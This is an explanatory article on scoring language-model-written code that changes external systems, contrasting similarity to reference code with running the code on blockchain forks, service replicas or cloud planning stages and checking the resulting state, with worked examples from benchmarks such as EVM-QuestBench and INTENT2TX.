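# Scoring model-written code by its effects on external systems or by comparison with reference code

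## Code that acts on external systems and two ways to score it

Language models now write a lot of code meant to change external systems, such as scripts that move tokens on a blockchain, edit a company's customer records or set up servers in a cloud account. An external system is a blockchain, database, web service, cloud account or similar system whose state outlasts the program that changes it. Evaluators can score this code in two basic ways. In reference matching, they score the model's code by its similarity to reference code, a solution that the evaluator considers correct. The alternative is to run the model's code and use a second program, called a validator, to read the external system's state before and after the run and check whether the required effects occurred.

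*EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 107 blockchain tasks, uses the instruction "Swap 0.1 BNB to USDT" as a running example. BNB is the native currency of the BNB Smart Chain blockchain, and USDT is a token whose price tracks the US dollar. Suppose one model writes a script that sends 0.1 BNB to PancakeSwap, an exchange that runs as a program on the chain. Another model's script sends the same amount to a rival exchange at a different address, using a function with a different name and different arguments. The user spends 0.1 BNB in both cases and receives about the same amount of USDT from either exchange.

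If the reference code happens to use PancakeSwap, reference matching accepts the first script and marks down the second. A validator that reads the two balances accepts both. (This simplifies the actual benchmark, whose swap validator also checks which exchange contract the script called.) A model could plausibly write the second script. *INTENT2TX* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 300 days of activity on Ethereum, the best-known programmable blockchain. It gives every model an address book that lists ten exchange contracts.

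### What happens when the script runs

A blockchain is a ledger that a network of computers keeps jointly. BNB Smart Chain and Ethereum both use the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) instruction set, so most of Ethereum's documentation also applies to BNB Smart Chain.

The ledger consists of accounts, each with an address and a balance of the native currency. The documentation page *Ethereum accounts* describes two kinds. A user account is controlled by whoever holds its private key, a secret number used for signing. The other kind, a smart contract, is controlled by code. It consists of a program and its stored data, and anyone can call the program's functions at the contract's address. Both exchanges in the example are smart contracts.

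A transaction is a signed instruction from a user account that takes the ledger from one state to the next. It specifies a receiving address and an amount of native currency to send, and it may include a data field that encodes a function call and its arguments. For the swap, the address is the exchange's, the amount is 0.1 BNB, and the data field contains the call.

Every transaction costs a gas fee, a charge for the computation it uses. In the worked example in *Transactions*, from the same documentation, Bob sends Alice 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and pays a fee of 0.0042 ETH. Alice's balance rises by 1 and Bob's falls by 1.0042. Anyone writing a validator has to know this, because a check that Bob's balance fell by exactly 1 would reject every correct transfer. (Ethereum's documentation also uses the word "validator" for the computers that process transactions. They have nothing to do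 with scoring code.)

Transactions can fail. For instance, an exchange contract will refuse a swap if the price has moved and the user would receive less than the minimum the script asked for. The failure undoes all the state changes the transaction had made, which is called a revert. *Gas and fees* states that the sender pays the fee whether or not the transaction succeeds, so the user still loses a small amount of money on a failed swap.

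Once a transaction is in a block, the chain has a receipt for it. The reference page for *eth_getTransactionReceipt* on Linea, another chain with Ethereum's interface, lists the receipt's main fields as a status (1 for success, 0 for failure), the gas used, and logs of the events that contracts emitted during the transaction.

Unlike native currency, a token such as USDT is a smart contract that keeps a table of who owns how much. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) defines the interface that most of these contracts share. Its `balanceOf` function returns an address's holdings, and `transfer` moves tokens and emits a Transfer event. The standard requires that event even for a transfer of zero tokens. Checking balances is therefore safer than relying on a receipt, which can have status 1 and a Transfer event in its logs even when no tokens moved.

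The same standard defines the allowance, the amount of a token that its owner permits another address to spend. Selling BNB needs no allowance, since the native currency is sent with the transaction. To sell USDT, the owner must call `approve` on the USDT contract, naming the exchange and an amount, before the exchange can collect the tokens. If a script skips the approval, the swap reverts. A script that approves too much leaves a permission on the ledger that the exchange can use later.

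Code that sends tokens must also use the right units. The EVM handles only whole numbers, according to OpenZeppelin's *ERC-20*, a guide from a maker of contract libraries, so nobody can send 1.5 tokens directly. Token contracts instead count in very small units, and a field called `decimals` records how many decimal places to show to humans. With 18 decimals, the usual choice, one token is 10^18 units and 0.1 of a token is 10^17. With 8 decimals, 0.1 of a token is only 10^7 units, so a script that assumed 18 would be off by a factor of ten billion. Models do get units wrong. Pan and colleagues show Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, writing "0.015874411512787778" into a field that takes only integers, where the correct entry was 15874411512787778.

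### The two scores and their errors

With this vocabulary the difference between the methods fits on one line. Write *c* for the model's code, *r* for the reference code, *s* for the state before the run, *s′* for the end state (the state of the external system after the code has run) and *p* for the task's parameters, here the amount, the two currencies and the user's address. Then

$$\text{matching score} = M(c, r), \qquad \text{validation score} = V(s, s', p).$$

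*V* depends on the code *c* only through the end state *s′*, so two different scripts that leave the same *s′* get the same verdict. *M* does not depend on any state, so the matching score is the same whether the user's account holds 100 BNB or none. Real scorers often mix the two, as in EVM-QuestBench's check on the exchange contract.

Either kind of scorer can accept a wrong solution, which is a false pass, or reject a correct one, which is a false fail. Marking down the swap through the rival exchange is a false fail. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on the testing teacher Cem Kaner's website, calls a false pass a miss and a false fail a false alarm. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats these errors more formally by comparing a decision procedure *D* with an imagined ground truth *G* that always gives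 the right answer. *D* is sound if *G* accepts every behaviour that *D* accepts, which rules out false passes. *D* is complete if it accepts every behaviour that *G* accepts, which rules out false fails. According to the survey, no procedure can in general be both sound and complete.

### Between the extremes

Textual comparison and a check on balances are the two ends of a range, with at least two methods in between.

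| Method | What the scorer compares | Runs the code? | Needs reference code? | Verdict on the rival-exchange script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | The wording of the two scripts | No | Yes | Low score |
| Structured calls | Contract, function and arguments | No | Yes | Reject |
| Reference end state | The state changes that each script causes | Yes, both | Yes | Accept, if the amounts are close |
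| Stated conditions | The end state and conditions drawn from the task | Yes | No | Accept |

Text similarity measures include BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts shared runs of words. Comparing structured calls at least ignores variable names and layout, because the scorer reduces each script to the calls it makes and checks them field by field. Pan and colleagues use this method for their main scores.

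They also use the third method, because different calls can serve the same intent. They run the reference transaction and the model's on a copy of Ethereum as it stood one block before the original transaction. They then compare the resulting changes, such as those in token balances, and accept differences below 1%. The rival-exchange script would pass if its price came within 1% of the reference's. But any mistake in the reference carries over to the scoring, so a script that buys the right token fails if the reference bought the wrong one.

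Only the fourth method can do without a reference solution. Yang and colleagues need just a task description and a validator to add a single-action task to their benchmark, but the validator then does a small part of the reference solution's job, which is to work out the right answer. For the instruction to transfer 15% of the user's BNB, the validator reads the starting balance and computes the 15% itself. "Swap 0.1 BNB to USDT" is harder because the instruction doesn't specify how much USDT the user should get, so whoever writes the validator must take a price from somewhere.

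### Oracles, postconditions and frame conditions

Software testing has a general name for whatever decides if an output is right: the test oracle. Barr and colleagues trace the term to William Howden in 1978. A passage by Howden from 1981, which the testing site DevelopSense reproduces, allows an oracle to be a table, a hand calculation, a simulation or even an informal description of the design. (Blockchain developers use "oracle" for something else, a tool that brings outside data such as prices onto the chain.)

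Barr and colleagues sort automated oracles into three groups, and the scoring methods fit these fairly well. A specified oracle checks behaviour against a statement of what should happen, as a validator with stated conditions does. A derived oracle comes from an existing artefact, such as an earlier version of the program, and comparison with the end state of a past transaction is close to this. An implicit oracle catches obvious faults such as crashes, and the blockchain equivalent of a crash is a revert. Text similarity and structured matching, the first two rows of the table, fit less well. Barr and colleagues require a practical test to do something to the system and then observe a response. These two methods do neither, so they are not tests by that definition.

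What should a specified oracle for the swap contain? First a postcondition, a statement of what must be true afterwards. Let *B* and *B′* be the user's BNB before and after in the smallest units, *U* and *U′* the same for USDT, *g* the gas fee, and *q* the amount of USDT that 0.1 BNB ought to buy. The postcondition is

$$B - B' = 10^{17} + g, \qquad U' - U \approx q.$$

The ≈ stands for a tolerance, the deviation from the expected effect that the validator still accepts.

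The oracle needs a frame condition as well as a postcondition. A frame condition states what must stay unchanged. For example, a third script could make the swap correctly and then, in a second transaction, give an unknown address an unlimited allowance over the user's other tokens. Both equations would still hold, but the address could take those tokens. An unrequested change like this is called a side effect.

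A frame condition that forbids all other changes would fail a correct swap, because the swap also raises the user's transaction counter, alters the exchange's reserves of both currencies and pays a network fee. Freezing the rival exchange's reserves would fail a correct script that trades there, which is the false fail the validator was supposed to avoid. A more sensible frame condition protects the user's own property by requiring that no other token balance and no allowance of the user's changes.

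There is no clear rule for how far such a list should go. The essay on Kaner's website reports the tester Doug Hoffman's 1998 argument that no one can fully specify the state in which a program leaves a system. A program that adds 2 and 2 may print 4 and also corrupt memory, delete a file or send unauthorised email, and a tester who looks only at the 4 will pass it. Each diagnostic a tester runs also changes the machine, so the next one inspects a slightly different system. Blockchains mostly avoid this second problem, because reading a balance from outside changes no state and costs no gas. The first problem remains, because a script may have affected any contract on the chain and the validator reads only the ones its author thought of.

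### Why lasting state raises the stakes

None of this matters much for a pure function, whose only effect is its return value. If a model writes a function that squares a number, the evaluator can run it on some inputs and compare the answers. The model could write the function in many ways, but the return value shows everything it did apart from its running time. It needs no frame condition because it changes no external state. Yang and colleagues observe that most earlier benchmarks that run code use stateless functions like this.

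A swap script's return value is almost useless as evidence that the swap worked. In EVM-QuestBench, the script returns only the transaction request, while its effects persist in the ledger. Unlike a squaring function, which can be run twice without harm, the swap spends 0.2 BNB if run twice. *Introduction to smart contracts* also warns that interactions with smart contracts are irreversible, so if a false pass leads someone to trust a model with a real account, they can lose money permanently.

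Whether code is correct also depends on when it runs. One reference transaction in Pan and colleagues' data spends 0.0534 ETH on a little-known token and has a deadline of 28 November 2025, written as a count of seconds. The exchange contract rejects the call after that. A model that reproduced this reference character for character would get a perfect matching score on any date, but its transaction would revert from 29 November onward.

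## Scoring by comparison with reference code

The most lenient reference-matching scorers give partial credit for every run of words that a script shares with the reference, and the strictest give credit only for an exact copy.

### Text similarity

BLEU dates from 2002. It splits both texts into symbols (in code, each name, number, string or punctuation mark) and looks for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive symbols. If *p*ₙ is the share of the model's n-grams that also occur in the reference, then

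$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

*BP* is a penalty for output shorter than the reference, and equals 1 otherwise.

Suppose the task is to send 30 tokens to a given address, and the reference is this script:

```js
const to = "0xA1…";
const amount = parseUnits("30", 18);
return token.transfer(to, amount);
```

(`parseUnits` converts 30 tokens into the contract's smallest units.) A model writes the same script but puts a stranger's address in the first line. One symbol out of 25 is now wrong. That spoils 1 of the 25 single symbols, 2 of the 24 pairs, 3 of the 23 triples and 4 of the 22 runs of four:

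$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{24}{25} \cdot \tfrac{22}{24} \cdot \tfrac{20}{23} \cdot \tfrac{18}{22}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.89.$$

A second model gets the address right but calls its variables `recipient` and `value` instead of `to` and `amount`. Its script does exactly what the reference does, but because four symbols differ, its BLEU score is 0.63, which is lower than the score of the script that sends the tokens to a stranger.

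Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to repair BLEU for code by averaging it with three other measures:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = w_1 B + w_2 W + w_3 T + w_4 D.$$

The weights *w* add up to 1, and *B* is the ordinary BLEU score. The second term, *W*, counts single symbols, with the language's keywords (`const` and `return` above) weighted five times as heavily as the rest. The third, *T*, compares syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program nest. The fourth, *D*, compares data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. Data flow catches some errors that the other terms miss. In one of the paper's examples, a function returns *y* when it should return *x*, but still scores 95 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on the syntax match.

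The last two terms, which compare syntax trees and data flow, don't catch the wrong address. Ren and colleagues drop the names at the leaves of the syntax tree and renumber the variables in the data flow, so that harmless renaming doesn't lower the score on these terms. An address is also a leaf, so changing it doesn't lower the score either. Both scripts therefore get full marks on these two terms.

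| Script | BLEU | CodeBLEU, equal weights | CodeBLEU, recommended weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Correct, two variables renamed | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

CodeBLEU narrows the gap between the two but still ranks them in the wrong order. With the recommended weights, the wrong recipient now lowers the score by only 0.01.

Ren and colleagues argued for CodeBLEU on the grounds that it agreed with programmers. They had ten people rate the output of several systems. On writing Java functions from descriptions, CodeBLEU correlated with the ratings at 0.977 and BLEU at 0.967. These correlations were computed from the average scores of only four systems, and a metric can rank four systems correctly but still score individual scripts inaccurately. On the bug-fixing task, both metrics gave high scores to poor output. One system had a BLEU of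 90 and a CodeBLEU of 81, although only 3% of its fixes matched the reference and the human raters gave it 1.4 out of 5. A bug fix usually changes a few symbols, so code that is still broken looks almost the same as the fixed version.

Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, tested this weakness directly. They took pairs of programs that behave identically and pairs that look alike but behave differently, made by small mutations such as deleting an arithmetic operator. CodeBLEU averaged 0.49 on the equivalent pairs and 0.97 on the look-alikes. (When the non-equivalent pairs were solutions to unrelated problems, as in an earlier study's design, their average was only 0.17 and the metric seemed to work well.)

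In blockchain code, a wrong completion can also score higher than a correct one. *SolBench* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a contract function that lets the owner withdraw tokens. A correct completion that condenses the last three statements of the reference into one gets a BLEU score of 0.59, while a wrong one that keeps the reference's layout but names a different interface gets 0.85.

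### What replaced them

By 2021, researchers had begun to score code by running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark of hand-written programming problems, reported that programs that behaved differently from the reference often had higher BLEU scores than programs equivalent to it. HumanEval instead runs each program against unit tests. Its score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes all the tests. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls pass@k the de facto standard.

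Text similarity is still used in smaller roles. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a system for generating code in several languages, uses CodeBLEU as a smooth signal of whether training is stable, never to choose between models. Text similarity has also stayed in use longer where code is hard to run. *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Domain-Specific Code Generation* (2023) used BLEU and CodeBLEU because its functions depended on particular platforms and many outside libraries. In a trial with tests, ChatGPT had passed 0 of 200. Infrastructure code posed a similar difficulty. *A Survey of using Large Language Models for Generating Infrastructure as Code* (Srivatsa, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) describes a project on Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, that used exact match, BLEU, a schema check and a comparison that accounts for Ansible's syntax.

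### Comparing calls field by field

That last comparison suggests a better kind of reference matching, in which the scorer compares only the calls. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues) made this the standard way to score a model's use of tools. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides the comparison into three levels: whether the output parses, whether it has the right functions and parameter names, and whether every value is also identical.

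INTENT2TX is the most detailed version for blockchains. The model doesn't write a script. It fills in a form with the contract's name and address, the function, the parameters (each with a type and a value) and the amount of ETH to send. Pan and colleagues then compute four scores. The format score *S*_fmt is 1 if the form is valid JSON, a common data format, and 0 otherwise. The logic score checks whether the call goes to the right place:

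$$S_{\text{log}} = 0.4\,[\text{address matches}] + 0.4\,[\text{function matches}] + 0.2\,[\text{contract name matches}],$$

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. For the parameter score, let *K* be the set of all parameter names in either the reference or the model's answer, plus the ETH amount. Then

$$S_{\text{prm}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} s(k), \qquad s(k) = 0.4\,[\text{key present}] + 0.3\,[\text{type matches}] + 0.3\,[\text{value matches}].$$

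The fourth score is a hard match, which Pan and colleagues call Pass@1 even though it runs nothing. It is 1 if *S*_log is at least 0.8 and *S*_prm is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. A wrong address or a wrong function leaves the logic score at 0.6 or less, so both must be right. The contract's name may be wrong, which is sensible, since the name isn't part of the transaction. The total is

$$S_{\text{final}} = 0.1\,S_{\text{fmt}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{log}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{prm}} + 0.4\,S_{\text{pass}}.$$

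Another example is the instruction "Swap 0.1 ETH to USDC" (USDC is another dollar token). The reference code could call Uniswap's version 2 router, the contract through which users trade on that exchange. The call's four parameters are the minimum output, the path of tokens to trade through, the recipient and the deadline. *K* contains these and the ETH amount, so it has five members.

Suppose a model sends the swap through the router of SushiSwap, a rival exchange whose function has the same name and parameters, and fills in the same values as the reference. The format and parameter scores are both 1, but the logic score is 0.4 because the address and contract name differ. These differences also rule out a hard match, so the total is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0 = 0.42.

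| Transaction | Logic | Parameters | Hard match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct swap through SushiSwap | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Correct swap through Uniswap version 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Reference's router, but a stranger receives the USDC | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.59 |

The third row scores worse than the second because Uniswap version 3 uses a different function that packs its arguments into a single parameter. The set *K* grows to six names, and only the ETH amount matches.

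In the last row the user pays 0.1 ETH and gets nothing. One of the five parameter values is wrong, which lowers the weighted total by one-fifth of 0.3, or 0.06. The hard match correctly rejects this transaction, but it also rejects the two correct swaps. The weighted total ranks the misdirected swap above both of them. Averages of the total score can therefore mislead, because they may rise when a model writes more transactions that are nearly right but still lose the money.

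For tasks with several steps, the scorer compares each step with the reference step in the same position and averages the results. One INTENT2TX task asks for two unrelated token transfers to the same address. If a model made both correctly but in the opposite order, the scorer would mark the contract address wrong in both steps.

### Values that the instruction does not determine

The SushiSwap example relied on the generous assumption that the model filled in the same deadline and minimum output as the reference. It is unclear how the model would get these values.

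Pan and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write INTENT2TX's instructions by working backwards from each past transaction to something a user might have typed. They told it to describe common actions casually and to leave out technical details. This makes the instructions realistic but removes information that the hard match requires. For example, the instruction for the 0.0534 ETH swap doesn't mention a deadline, but the reference's deadline is a particular second in November 2025, which a model could match only by chance.

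Rounding causes the same problem. The instruction for one of the two transfers just mentioned gives the amount as "15,107,747.49 SPELL", but the reference code sends 15,107,747.493136224938278790. A model that sent exactly the amount in the instruction would fail.

The score also depends on parameter names, which have no effect on the transaction because it contains only the values in order. Of three token contracts in the paper's examples, one calls the amount in a transfer `_value` and two call it `amount`. If a model is asked to send the token LPT, whose contract uses `_value`, and writes `amount` instead, then by the published formulas *K* contains both names and neither matches. The parameter score drops to 0.5, and the transaction fails the hard match.

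The results fit this account. Without worked examples in the prompt, the 16 models achieved a hard match on between 0% and 6% of single-step tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a logic score of 0.53 and a hard-match rate of 1%. When Pan and colleagues added three similar solved tasks to the prompt, the range rose to 19–42%. Solved examples reveal a contract's address and its parameter names, so a good part of this gain probably comes from information that the instruction did not supply. Some of the failures are the models' own mistakes, such as misremembering LPT's address, which isn't in the address book. These models are about a year old or older, and newer ones would presumably do better on addresses and units, but no improvement in ability will let a model guess a deadline. When the researchers ran the transactions, far more had the same effects as the reference than had passed the hard match.

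An evaluator can exempt such values. Song and colleagues put placeholders in the reference wherever a parameter has no single right answer, and the scorer skips them. This removes the false fails but allows false passes. The minimum output protects the user from a bad price, so if the scorer skips it, a swap with a minimum of zero passes, and the user may get almost nothing for the ETH. A better check would require a deadline in the future and a minimum within a few percent of the market price, but the scorer would then need the time and the price as well as the reference.

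### Where reference matching is the better choice

Field-by-field comparison is still useful because it needs only the two calls, with no blockchain, database or cloud account, and gives the same answer every time. Patil and colleagues say this is why their method can cover thousands of functions. Live systems can also make results hard to repeat. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of data formats for agents, used about 2,040 tasks from Patil and colleagues' leaderboard but left out the categories that rely on real public web services, because those services' responses change over time.

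Field-by-field scores are also useful for diagnosing errors. In the Llama 3.1 8B example with the decimal number in an integer field, the model had also chosen the function that sells ETH for tokens when the user wanted the reverse. Running that transaction would fail at the decimal number, before the call was assembled. The comparison reveals both errors, with a logic score of 0.6 for the function and mismatched values for the amounts.

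Sometimes running the code is too risky or impossible. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, used a benchmark that contacts Amazon's cloud directly, and they warn of a persistent risk of creating real resources by accident. An evaluator with no safe copy of a system may have no better option than to compare the calls in the model's code with those in the reference code.

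Comparison with reference code works best when the instruction allows only one solution. If a user gives the token contract, the recipient and the exact amount, there is usually only one sensible call, so a strict comparison that ignores parameter names will rarely reject a correct answer. In Ren and colleagues' bug-fixing task, where there was usually one right fix, exact match correlated more closely with human ratings (0.999) than CodeBLEU did (0.979).

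### When the reference is wrong

Comparison with reference code assumes that the reference is correct. Nekrasov and colleagues checked this for IaC-Eval, a Terraform benchmark, by running its "ground truth" scripts. Terraform creates cloud resources from a script that describes them. Only 89% of the scripts passed initialisation, in which Terraform fetches the plugins a script needs, and 59% passed planning, in which it works out the changes it would make. The failures were caused by syntax errors, semantic errors and missing packages.

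IaC-Eval checks the planned resources against written rules for each task instead of scoring models by similarity to these scripts, so the broken scripts did not directly distort its results. The rules had problems too, and some still failed after the researchers updated the program that evaluates them. Under reference matching, a model that copied one of the broken 41% would get full marks for a script that Terraform can't plan, and a model that fixed the error would lose marks for the fix.

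INTENT2TX avoids this fault, because Pan and colleagues kept only transactions that had succeeded on the real chain. But a successful transaction may still not match its instruction. One instruction asks for a swap with a deadline of 5 May 2025 at 1:26:51 PM GMT, while the reference's deadline, 1746274011, is 3 May at 12:06:51 PM. A model that converts the stated time correctly can't achieve a hard match. The instruction for the 0.0534 ETH swap may have a worse error, since it asks for at least 153.71 million tokens, but the reference's minimum is about 1,537 million if the token has the usual 18 decimals. Gemini probably misplaced a decimal point when it wrote the instruction. Pan and colleagues checked only a sample of the instructions by hand.

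The obvious precaution is to run every reference before using it, as Chen and colleagues did for SolBench. They started with 6,653 functions from contracts in use on Ethereum, tested whether each compiled and deployed in their environment, and kept 4,178. Some of the rejected functions were probably sound but did things the environment couldn't handle, such as creating new tokens. This check removes part of the method's main advantage because the evaluator needs a running system, though only once per task instead of once per answer. It also would not have caught the wrong dates and amounts in INTENT2TX, which someone has to find by comparing the instruction with the transaction.

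## Running the code on a resettable copy of the external system

The model's script has to run before a validator can check the end state. Every run on the real BNB Smart Chain would irreversibly spend real money, so Yang and colleagues run each script on a fork, a local copy of the live chain's state where transactions have no real consequences.

### From instruction to end state in EVM-QuestBench

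Yang and colleagues make the fork with Anvil, a program that runs a private EVM chain on an ordinary computer. Anvil fetches each account or contract from a live node when a transaction first touches it, rather than downloading the whole ledger, and keeps all changes local. A script on the fork can therefore trade with PancakeSwap's actual contract and reserves.

The runner, the program that controls the evaluation, begins by creating a new account with 100 BNB, a selection of tokens and some shares in exchange reserves. Nobody has to buy these assets, because whoever operates a fork can write balances straight into its ledger. The runner also deploys a few test contracts and then takes a snapshot, a saved state to which it can return. A task that needs one transaction then goes like this:

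1. The runner restores the snapshot, which returns any tokens that the previous task spent.
2. It picks one of several phrasings of the task, fills in random amounts and sends the instruction to the model.
3. The model writes a TypeScript module containing a function called `executeSkill`. The runner calls this function with the addresses of the local node, the test account and the relevant contracts.
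4. The function returns an unsigned transaction.
5. The runner records the state, signs the transaction, submits it to the fork, and records the state again along with the receipt.

For tasks with several transactions, the model first writes a plan, then writes one transaction at a time. After each transaction, the runner reports whether it succeeded and what changed, and the model can look up balances or allowances before it continues. The runner doesn't restore the snapshot between steps because a USDT swap, for example, needs the allowance that the previous step created.

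The model never receives the account's private key, so its code can't spend from the account, and every payment happens in step 5, between the two recordings. If a script had the key, it could send a transaction before the first recording, and the validator would then measure the change from the wrong starting balance. Even without the key, a script can still interfere with the local node because it receives the node's address.

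The runner marks a response invalid before the signing step if it has no code block, if `executeSkill` is missing or takes the wrong arguments, or if the returned object has no receiving address or isn't a transaction that the ethers.js library can encode. In multi-step tasks, an unreadable control message also makes a response invalid. The score therefore partly measures whether a model follows the interface. Devstral-2512, a coding model, averaged 2,892 of 6,200 points on single-transaction tasks but only 22 of 4,500 on multi-step ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to repeated errors such as forgetting to import ethers.js. Across all 10,700 attempts by 20 models, 18% scored zero because the code failed to execute or broke the interface rules, and under 5% because the transaction reverted.

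### Which block to copy

A fork copies the chain as it stood at a particular block. Yang and colleagues don't fix the block, so each run copies the latest one. All 107 tasks in a run start from the same state, which makes their scores comparable. But prices move and traders add or withdraw reserves between runs. Each run seems to test one model on all the tasks, so two models on the leaderboard may have faced slightly different markets.

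The effect was probably small. The models' ranking hardly changed over five rounds (the average rank correlation between rounds was 0.96). The validators also work out expected amounts from the fork's own state, which helps. But an exchange's reserves of a token can shrink so much over a year that a correct swap reverts, and five rounds run close together would not reveal this.

Yang and colleagues recommend recording the block number for strict reproducibility. Returning to that block later requires an archive node, which stores the chain's past states, because ordinary nodes usually keep only the latest. Pan and colleagues also need an archive node for INTENT2TX's past transactions.

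### Replicas, replays and inferred state

Outsiders can't copy Slack's servers the way they can copy a public blockchain, whose whole state and compiled contract code are public. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) instead built replicas of four commercial services: Slack for messaging, Box for files, Linear for project management, and Google Calendar. Each replica keeps its state in a database and answers the same web requests as the original. When the model's code sends a request to slack.com, the sandbox redirects it to the replica. Every task starts with a fresh database filled from a template, and the sandbox saves the tables before and after the run.

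Pysklo and colleagues treat a service as a function *f* that takes a request *r* and a state *S* and returns a new state and a response. Their replica *f̂* has to satisfy

$$\hat f(r, S) = f(r, S) \quad \text{for every state } S \text{ and every } r \in R^*,$$

where *R*\* contains only the requests that the benchmark's tasks use. This limits the work to 108 endpoints (addresses that each handle one kind of request) for 224 tasks. The weakness is that the model under test chooses its own requests. If it finds a valid solution through an endpoint outside *R*\*, the replica can't carry it out, and the result is a false fail.

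Pysklo and colleagues tested the replicas by sending the same requests to them and to the real services, then comparing the structure of the responses, such as field names, data types and error codes. They also had a language model probe the real services with bad inputs to find undocumented errors. Matching structure is a weaker condition than the equation, which also requires the new states to be equal. A replica that returned a well-formed confirmation but stored the wrong value would pass the comparison.

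Past transactions can also supply the state, at least when the code under test is a smart contract. A contract runs only when someone calls it, so the test must include calls. For *SolContractEval*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite 124 Ethereum contracts. They test each new contract by replaying the first 1,000 transactions that users sent to the original, in order and with the same senders and amounts, on a local network that they reset before each test. The order matters because a user can't transfer tokens before receiving them. The new contract passes if its successes and reverts, return values, events and main stored variables all match the original's. The best of six models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote code that compiled in 85% of first attempts and passed in 41%. Replay tests the functions that people use, but it misses faults in any function that none of the 1,000 transactions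 called.

The option that takes the least work is to build no external system. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) points out that AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build. In the paper's own benchmark, language models simulate a payment company's services. Another model reads the whole conversation and infers what the company's database would contain if there were one, which the paper calls the proxy state. A judge, also a language model, compares the proxy state with the expected result.

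Human annotators found 92% of 50 sampled proxy states correct. In 82.7% of sampled conversations, two experts and the judge all agreed on whether the user's goal had been completed. The scores depend on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, GPT-5's completion rate fell from 86% to 76%, and those of four other models fell by 5 to 12 points. The five models kept the same ranking, so a proxy state may be good enough for ranking models, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a model succeeds.

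### How far simulation overstates success

In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a benchmark replaces real state changes with text. Their 40 tasks run on a computer with working calendar, email, notes and reminder applications. Resetting such a computer is harder than restoring a fork, so they rebuild each task's environment twice from scratch and check that the two snapshots agree before accepting the task. They also exclude tasks that depend on the real clock or on live web services.

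In the normal version of each task, a verifier checks the final state of the applications and files. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the model only had to write out the updates as text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose from 59.8 to 66.7 out of 100, and Qwen3.5-Plus's from 59.7 to 64.6.

Most of the increase came from a few cases. Of the 80 combinations of model and task, seven had failed outright on the real system, and their scores rose by an average of 77 points in the text version. Another 13 rose by an average of 14 points because the text version didn't expose problems such as invalid entries or missing files. These 20 cases alone would have raised the overall average by 9 points. The actual rise was about 6, so the other 60 must have fallen by an average of about 4 points. That drop could be ordinary variation, since the main scores come from a single run per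 task. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that permissions and unstable software affect the scores, so the real system may also have caused some of the seven failures.

The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is believable. Across the 11 models that Liang and colleagues tested, 95% of the unsuccessful runs on the real system had missing, incomplete or misdirected writes to applications. A model can make these mistakes and still describe the right change.

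### How deep to run infrastructure code

An evaluator can also run a cloud infrastructure script only partway to a working system. The script passes through several stages on the way, and each can reveal errors that the earlier ones miss.

| Stage | What happens | Example of an error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | A tool parses the script | An unclosed bracket |
| Schema check | A tool compares the script with the provider's list of resources and properties | A property that the service doesn't have |
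| Plan | Terraform or a similar tool works out the changes without making them | A lookup of a network that doesn't exist |
| Policy check on the plan | A program applies written rules to the planned resources | A database without the required backups |
| Deployment | The cloud provider creates the resources | An outdated machine image |
| Intent check on the deployment | The evaluator compares the running system with the request | A working server in the wrong region |

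IaC-Eval stops at the policy check. As Nekrasov and colleagues describe, a program called Open Policy Agent checks the resources and the dependencies between them against each task's rules, which state what the user wanted. GPT-4 passed 19% of these tasks on the first attempt, compared with 87% for Python problems. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026), which builds on IaC-Eval, reports validation, planning and policy failures separately, so readers can tell whether a model writes invalid Terraform or valid Terraform for the wrong infrastructure.

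Separate rates can be misread because each may have a different denominator. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) computes its planning rate only over scripts that passed validation. If 50 of 100 scripts passed validation and 45 of those passed planning, the reported planning rate would be 90%, although only 45% of all the scripts had produced a plan.

*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) also scores code without deploying it. Models edit programs written with Amazon's Cloud Development Kit, which lets developers define cloud resources in languages such as Python. The evaluator runs each edited program to produce a template, a file that lists the resources to create, and checks it with unit tests. The best of 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34 of 100 tasks.

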